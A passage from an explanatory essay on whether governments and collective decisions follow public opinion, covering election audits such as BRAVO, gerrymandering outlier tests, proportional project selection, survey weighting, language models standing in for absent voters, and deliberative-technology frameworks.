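People also answer questions they have never thought about. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati for their opinion of the "Public Affairs Act", which didn't exist, and about a third gave one. A majority made up partly of answers like these is weak evidence that a legislature is unrepresentative. Referendum results avoid some of this problem, as Matsusaka argues, because voters judge the exact law after hearing a campaign and know that their answer counts. But referendums leave out everyone who doesn't vote.

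A survey can also ask people what they want without asking what they would give up for it. Lindqvist, Persson and Sundell (2025), in *What Are the Economic Consequences of Aligning Policies with Public Opinion?*, found that people in many countries want more spending on health, education, pensions, the police and the environment. About half don't want higher taxes for any income group, and most of the others want them only for the rich. In the years after a survey, governments whose spending moved entirely in the direction people wanted could expect a budget balance about 2.2 per cent of GDP worse than governments whose spending moved entirely in the opposite direction.

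This puts a government that follows each majority in the position of Pettit's imaginary party, which promised more spending without new taxes. It doesn't show that voters are foolish, since people have mostly balanced budgets sensibly when researchers gave them interactive tools to do it. Lindqvist and colleagues point out that these people may have formed their preferences during the exercise, so it is unclear whether their original answers or their later ones are what they "really" want. Supporters of deliberation would choose the later ones.

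The choice of issues also affects how closely laws and public opinion appear to agree. Pollsters ask about controversial questions, not settled ones such as whether to bring back Prohibition. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki think that agreement would be higher if they could include all the laws that people take for granted. This is probably true, but it wouldn't raise agreement on the issues people still argue about. There may also be popular ideas that no politician has proposed, which a list of bills would leave out.

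Following a majority, in a survey or elsewhere, can do a lot of harm overall if the minority has much more at stake. The majority's answers in a survey also aren't a shared intention in Bratman's sense, because the respondents haven't agreed with one another on anything. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki claim only that public opinion is imperfect but presumptively legitimate. On that view, a mismatch between a law and a survey is a reason to ask for an explanation, though there may be a good one.

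### Slowing majorities on purpose

A country that makes laws hard to pass will inevitably fail to pass some popular ones. In the United States, some of this difficulty was intended. *The Federalist*, a series of essays defending the Constitution in 1787 and 1788, presented the Senate as a protection against the people's own "temporary errors and delusions".

Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki have some sympathy with this argument. They stress that about 80 per cent of the bills that passed both chambers had majority support, and conclude that the system is even harder on unpopular bills than on popular ones. However, 73 per cent of the bills were popular to begin with, so the obstacles to passage raised the proportion only slightly. The Senate stopped four more unpopular bills than the House did, but it also stopped 23 more of the popular ones.

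A slow system might still follow opinion in the long run. In *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, Caughey and Warshaw (2017) studied American states from 1936 to 2014 and found their responsiveness reassuring overall. But delay corrects a temporary error only if people change their minds, and Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki found that opinion rarely moved much on issues that came up repeatedly.

The best example in the data of a case for delay is the attempted repeal of Obama's health-care law. A majority favoured repeal in 2014, and Congress voted for it in 2015, but Obama vetoed the bill. By 2017 most people opposed repeal, so the veto arguably saved them from a decision they would have regretted. It is less clear what delay protects people from when large majorities of both parties' voters want the same thing, as they did with background checks for gun buyers. Blocking that bill left the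 existing law in place without requiring a majority to support it.

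## Computational checks on a decision

Surveys of many laws or elections can show how often decisions go against what people want, but not whether a particular decision did. Several computer methods test single decisions, but each covers only one step between what people think and what a government does, so a decision can pass one test and fail another.

### From ballots to the reported result

A *risk-limiting audit* checks the reported winner of an election against the paper ballots. Officials read randomly chosen ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence never gets strong enough, they count every ballot, and the hand count replaces the reported result. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) defines the *risk limit* as the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. According to *Auditing Elections*, a risk limit of 5 per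 cent means that a wrong outcome has at least a 95 per cent chance of leading to a full hand count. It doesn't mean that 5 per cent of audited results are wrong. If one reported result in 100 were wrong, at most one in 2,000 would still be wrong after the audit.

Stark (2022) describes BRAVO as the simplest and most widely tried method. In *BRAVO* (2012), Lindeman, Stark and Yates adapted it from a test by the statistician Abraham Wald. Suppose the reported winner of a two-candidate race has 55 per cent of the vote:

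1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random. If it is for the reported winner, multiply the score by 0.55/0.50 = 1.10. If it is for the loser, multiply by 0.45/0.50 = 0.90. Put the ballot back and draw again.
3. Stop when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit of 0.05.

A tie is the hardest wrong result to detect. In a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.10 or 0.90, so the score stays the same on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, because otherwise a gambler who stopped at 20 would make money on average. If the reported winner actually lost, the chance is even lower.

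If the winner really did get 55 per cent, the score tends to rise slowly. After 100 ballots that split 60 to 40, it is only about 4.5. It takes about 600 ballots on average to reach 20. *Risk-Limiting Bayesian Polling Audits for Two Candidate Elections* (2019) explains that if the true share could only be 50 or 55 per cent, no test with the same limits on error would need a smaller sample.

| Winner's share | Average number of ballots |
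|---|---|
| 60% | 150 |
| 56% | 415 |
| 55% | 600 |
| 51% | 15,000 |

These numbers don't depend on how many people voted. In November 2026, Texas began its first mandatory audit of this kind. It included the US Senate race, which James Talarico won by 12 points, or about 1.19 million votes (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). At that margin, BRAVO would require only about 400 of the roughly ten million ballots.

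BRAVO can also lead to a full count when the reported winner did win. If the winner's true share is 52 per cent instead of the reported 55, the score tends to fall, and officials will probably have to count every ballot to confirm the winner.

Audits that compare individual paper ballots with the machine's record of each one need smaller samples, but many voting systems record only batch totals. Georgia's audit of the November 2026 elections therefore compared batches. Officials hand-counted 600 batches, containing about 1.05 million ballots, to check 20 contests. About 99.98 per cent of the votes matched, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). A newer method may make much of this work unnecessary. Stark (2023) calculates that it would have needed about 1,300 ballot cards for Georgia's 2022 audit, which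 tabulated more than 231,000.

Ranked ballots are harder to audit because the order of elimination matters. In Alaska's 2022 special election, Peltola won the final round by 5,240 votes, after Begich had been eliminated by 5,163. An audit of the final round alone could have missed a mistake that eliminated the wrong candidate. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) extends the method to ranked elections with several seats, where the audit has to confirm every winner.

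All these audits depend on the paper ballots being correct. If a machine prints the wrong choice and the voter doesn't notice, a hand count will repeat the error. In 2020, Matthew Bernhard and colleagues tested whether voters notice such errors, using a mock election in which machines were programmed to change one vote on every printed ballot. Only 40 per cent of participants looked over their ballots, and fewer than 7 per cent told a poll worker that something was wrong.

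### From votes to seats

Even when the votes are counted correctly, the side with fewer votes can win more districts, which is called the referendum paradox. This can happen by accident or because somebody drew the map to produce that result. Computers can help distinguish the two by drawing many other maps under the same rules for comparison.

Suppose nine voters live on a square grid, and the four who support a bill live in the corners:

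| | | |
|---|---|---|
| For | Against | For |
| Against | Against | Against |
| For | Against | For |

There are ten ways to divide the square into three connected districts of three voters. In eight of them, the bill's supporters win one district. They win two only if the districts are the three rows or the three columns. A map is an *outlier* if its result is at the far end of the range that the alternative maps produce. The row map isn't a strong outlier, since one map in five gives the same result, but it shows that a tidy-looking map can produce an unusual result.

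A state has too many possible district maps to list, so researchers sample them. A common method, called ReCom, merges two neighbouring districts and draws a random network that connects all the precincts in the merged area without loops. It then cuts one link to split the network into two new districts with nearly equal populations. After thousands of these steps, researchers apply past votes to each map and count the seats each party would have won.

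The political scientist Jowei Chen drew 3,000 congressional maps of North Carolina for a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 2019. In 2016, Republicans had won ten of the state's 13 seats in the House of Representatives with 53 per cent of the vote. Democrats would have won at least one more seat under every one of Chen's maps than under the real map, and three or four more under 77 per cent of them.

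It can be hard to tell whether a sample represents all the legal maps. Maria Chikina, Alan Frieze and Wesley Pegden found a way around this in 2017, and applied it to Pennsylvania. Their test starts from the real map and makes a long series of small random changes. If the real map is more extreme than all but a fraction ε of the maps in the series, then the probability that a map chosen at random from the legal ones would look so unusual is at most

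√(2ε)

If only one map in a million is as extreme as the real one, this probability is at most about 0.0014.

The main dispute is over which maps count as legal. If the rules in the nine-voter example required rectangular districts, only the rows and the columns would qualify. Both give the bill's supporters two districts, so neither would be an outlier. Chen's maps followed the criteria that North Carolina's legislators had adopted, except for partisan advantage. In her dissent in the 2019 case, Justice Elena Kagan argued that this spared judges from inventing their own standard of fairness. Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the majority opinion that federal courts can't decide such cases, objected that this approach let the people accused of rigging the map choose the standard. A legislature's own rules are a good benchmark for whether it drew a map to favor one party, unless it wrote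 the rules for that purpose too.

A similar dispute concerns race. Moon Duchin and Douglas Spencer reported in 2021 that none of two million Alabama maps drawn without regard to race had two districts with Black majorities. Maps that ignore race are the wrong comparison if the aim is to give Black voters a fair chance to elect candidates they prefer, though one could conclude from these maps that a neutral process wouldn't create two such districts.

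A typical map can also be very unrepresentative. Republicans often win 30 to 40 per cent of the vote in Massachusetts but haven't won a House seat there since 1994. Duchin and colleagues found in 2019 that Republican voters are spread so evenly across the state that, with the votes cast in several past elections, every possible map would give Democrats all nine seats. No map could then be an outlier, even though a third of the voters would have no representative from their party.

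### From approvals to a chosen set

Some votes choose several things at once, such as the projects in a city budget. If officials fund the projects with the most votes, one large group can choose every winner. In 2015, the computer scientist Haris Aziz and colleagues proposed a minimum standard called *justified representation*. If *n* people choose *k* projects of equal cost, then any *n*/*k* people who all approve the same project must include at least one who approves a winning project.

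Suppose 100 residents choose five projects, so 20 people are enough to have a claim:

| Residents | Number | Projects they approve |
|---|---|---|
| North | 60 | A, B, C, D, E |
| South | 25 | F |
| West | 15 | G |

The five most popular projects, A to E, win. One can check this result by counting, for each losing project, the supporters who approve none of the winners. F has 25 such supporters, so the result fails the check. Funding F instead of E fixes this. The 15 supporters of G still get nothing, but they are too few to have a claim.

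This check is quick even for a large city, but it is easy to pass. Suppose the city funds A, F, G and two projects that nobody approves. The result passes because every northern resident approves A, even though northern residents make up 60 per cent of the city and get only one of the five projects. *Extended justified representation* is stricter. For any whole number ℓ, if a group has at least ℓ × *n*/*k* members who all approve the same ℓ projects, then at least one member must approve ℓ of the winners. The 60 northern residents are a large enough group for ℓ = 3 and agree on five projects, but each approves only one winner, so the result fails.

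Checking the extended version is co-NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. The obvious approach is to look at every set of ℓ projects that a group might agree on, but with 100 projects there are about 17 trillion sets of ten. Showing that no violation exists is much harder than confirming one that has been found, which only requires identifying the group and its projects.

Markus Brill and Jannik Peters found in 2023 that an even stricter version of the standard is easy to check. In their version, a group of ℓ × *n*/*k* people only has to agree on one losing project to have a claim to ℓ winners. The check counts, for each losing project and each value of ℓ, the supporters who approve fewer than ℓ winners, and the result fails if any count reaches ℓ × *n*/*k*. With 100 projects and ten winners, that takes 900 counts. Any result that passes also meets the extended standard.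 If a group agrees on ℓ projects and none of its members approves ℓ winners, at least one of those projects must have lost, so the result fails the check.

The Method of Equal Shares, which Aarau used for its budget, always passes this stricter test when projects cost the same. When costs differ, a group's claim depends on its share of the budget, so a quarter of the voters can claim a project that costs up to a quarter of the budget.

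The test protects only people who agree on a project. If 19 of the 100 residents want the same playground and nothing else, the city can turn them down every year and still pass the test. Approvals also don't measure how much people care. A resident who mildly likes a flower bed and one who can't leave home without a ramp each count as one supporter.

### From participants to everyone

People who don't take part in a decision may want something different from those who do. *Survey weighting* estimates what the result would have been if everyone had taken part, by giving more weight to participants from under-represented groups.

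Suppose half a town's residents own their homes and half rent, but 80 of the 100 people at a meeting are owners. A new bus lane has the support of 40 per cent of the owners and 70 per cent of the renters, so support at the meeting is 46 per cent. If the two groups were weighted equally, support would be 55 per cent, a majority. The weighting makes the estimate less precise because 20 renters now account for half of it. The result is only about as precise as a survey of 64 people.

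Weighting can work with very skewed samples. Wei Wang and colleagues surveyed about 346,000 users of the Xbox game console before the 2012 US presidential election. The sample was 93 per cent male, compared with 47 per cent of the electorate. They modelled support in thousands of small groups and weighted each group by its share of the electorate. Their estimates were about as good as leading poll averages.

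This depends on the renters who attended being like those who stayed at home. If only 45 per cent of the absent renters want the bus lane, support in a large town is about 42.5 per cent, and the meeting's unweighted figure of 46 per cent was closer to that than the weighted figure of 55. In online surveys, an answer may also not come from a person. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI program that passed 99.8 per cent of the attention checks meant to screen out careless or fake respondents.

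Language models can also fill in the missing votes. Majumdar and colleagues, cited by Li and Pournaras, gave models the characteristics of absent voters and had the models vote for them. They found that the models chose less consistently on complicated ballots than on simple ones, but that their votes could still bring results closer to those of full participation, particularly under the Method of Equal Shares.

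In 2025, Tianyi Peng and colleagues ran 19 studies that compared Americans with "digital twins", language models given detailed survey answers from the same people. The twins' answers were 75 per cent accurate, but their correlation with the real answers was only about 0.2. Accuracy can be this high despite the low correlation if it means closeness on the answer scale. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A model that answers 50 for everyone is off by 25 points on average, so it is 75 per cent accurate, but it gives no information about how people differ. The twins were no more accurate than models given only people's demographics, though their answers correlated better with the real ones.

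They also did worse on political questions than on social ones, and worse for people with less education and lower incomes. This is a serious drawback for filling in missing votes, since those people are also less likely to vote.

In another 2025 study, Leah von der Heyde and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to predict how individual Germans had voted in 2017. It overestimated support for the Greens and the Left, and was most accurate for typical party supporters. Also in 2025, Joseph Suh and colleagues trained models on the answers of different social groups to more than 3,000 survey questions, which reduced the gap between predicted and real opinion by up to 46 per cent.

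Newer models may predict better, but even the best possible guess about each person can give the wrong total. Suppose 40 people vote, 28 for a plan and 12 against. Of the 60 who stay away, 27 would support it and 33 would oppose it, but the model has no data that distinguish the supporters from the opponents. If everyone voted, the plan would win by 55 to 45. The model's best guess for each absent person is "against", which is right 55 per cent of the time. If it casts those 60 votes, the plan loses by 72 to 28. Using the model to estimate the proportion of supporters in the group avoids this, but it is then estimating public opinion, much like a weighted survey, rather than representing individuals.

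Errors also don't cancel out when one model stands in for many people. Li and Pournaras warn that a single bias would affect every vote routed through the model. Researchers can test a model by hiding some participants' answers and having it predict them, but this measures only how well it predicts the answers of people who took part.

### From stated views to policy

A government can know what people want and still do something else. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, propose a framework for measuring how well the actions of any powerful institution or AI system fit the will of the people they affect. It starts with a *will matrix*, a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement about the future, such as "the town doesn't flood". Each entry records how well the statement fits what that person wants. A second table records how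 well each statement describes each possible outcome. Then

fit of an outcome for one person = sum over statements of (person's entry × how well the statement describes the outcome)

Suppose five residents are deciding whether to build a flood wall, which would prevent flooding but require a new tax:

| | No flooding | No new tax | Fit of wall | Fit of no wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three hill residents | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
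| Each of two riverside residents | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Total for all five | | | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The wall has the higher total, but three of the five residents would be better off without it. The same matrix therefore supports opposite decisions, depending on whether the town adds up the scores or follows the majority. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their framework needs an aggregation rule but deliberately don't choose one, so the framework doesn't solve the central problem of social choice.

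The result also depends on predictions. If the wall has only an even chance of stopping a flood, its expected total falls to 1.45, and not building it is better by the same measure. A full check would require listing the possible actions, predicting the effects of each, and comparing those effects with what people want. Governments already do each of these to some extent, but an error in any of them can change the result.

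Filling in the matrix is another obstacle. If everyone on Earth contributed one statement and spent a year doing nothing but rating statements, at ten seconds each, they would fill only 0.04 per cent of it. In a town of a thousand residents with one statement each, everyone could rate every statement in less than three hours.

Parts of this framework exist. Konya and colleagues point to Polis in Taiwan and to Remesh, an online platform that supported United Nations peacemaking in Libya. Both platforms collect people's views, which is only the start of the process. Konya and colleagues describe their own proposals as sketches or hypotheses. They also estimate that about 5 of the 20 terawatts of power that humanity uses go towards things people want, but this measures energy rather than importance, so an aluminium smelter could count for more than a hospital.

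Kato, Kudo and colleagues (2022), in *Social Co-OS*, have a more specific proposal for local communities, which they call *group intention diagnostics*. It has three steps:

1. Simulate the options. For a community that produces its own energy, Kato and colleagues varied the assumptions about residents, businesses, power plants and storage to produce about 20,000 possible results. They scored each on the local economy, the use of renewable energy and the cost to households.
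2. Ask residents to choose between pairs of options. A program learns from the answers how much weight each resident gives to the three values, so nobody has to rank 20,000 options.
3. Place the residents and the options on the same triangular chart, which shows where the majority and any minorities stand.

The chart also shows suggested compromises that trade two values against each other while the third stays fixed, since Kato and colleagues expect these to be easier to discuss. Its reference point for the whole group is an average. If six residents give cost 60 per cent of the weight and four give it 20 per cent, the average is 44 per cent, a weight that none of them gave. Kato and colleagues therefore treat the average as a starting point and allow the final choice to be closer to what a minority wants.

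They have built these basic functions and a demonstration that uses local energy as its example. They hope that a later version could work out a group's intention from people's behaviour, without asking them. Their early evidence for this is weak. They compared 47 measures of activity in a simulated home with five personality traits, and the strongest correlation was 0.49, between neuroticism and the movement of a small desk. With 235 comparisons, about 12 would look statistically significant by chance. Even a reliable measure of personality would be a poor guide to whether someone wants a solar farm.

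The method can also make a minority look selfish. Kato and colleagues suggest having everyone accept shared goals when they join, then showing them how far their preferences depart from those goals. Someone with a good reason to object to the goals would look the same on the chart as someone who just wanted a cheaper bill.

### What people would want on reflection

Konya and colleagues give the example of a person who opposes a tax law because they think it will raise their taxes, when it would lower them. An audit would count this person's vote correctly and a perfect language model would predict it, but neither would reveal that the vote depends on a mistake.

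One could try to correct the mistake by calculating what people would want if they understood the world perfectly, an idea that Konya and colleagues cite from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A model could predict this, but nobody could check the prediction, because nobody understands the world perfectly. The nearest available test is to give people better information and ask them again, as deliberative polls do, but someone still has to choose the information. Two accurate briefings that stress different facts could leave the same person with different opinions of the tax law, and the ballots can't be used to calculate which opinion that person would hold after enough thought.
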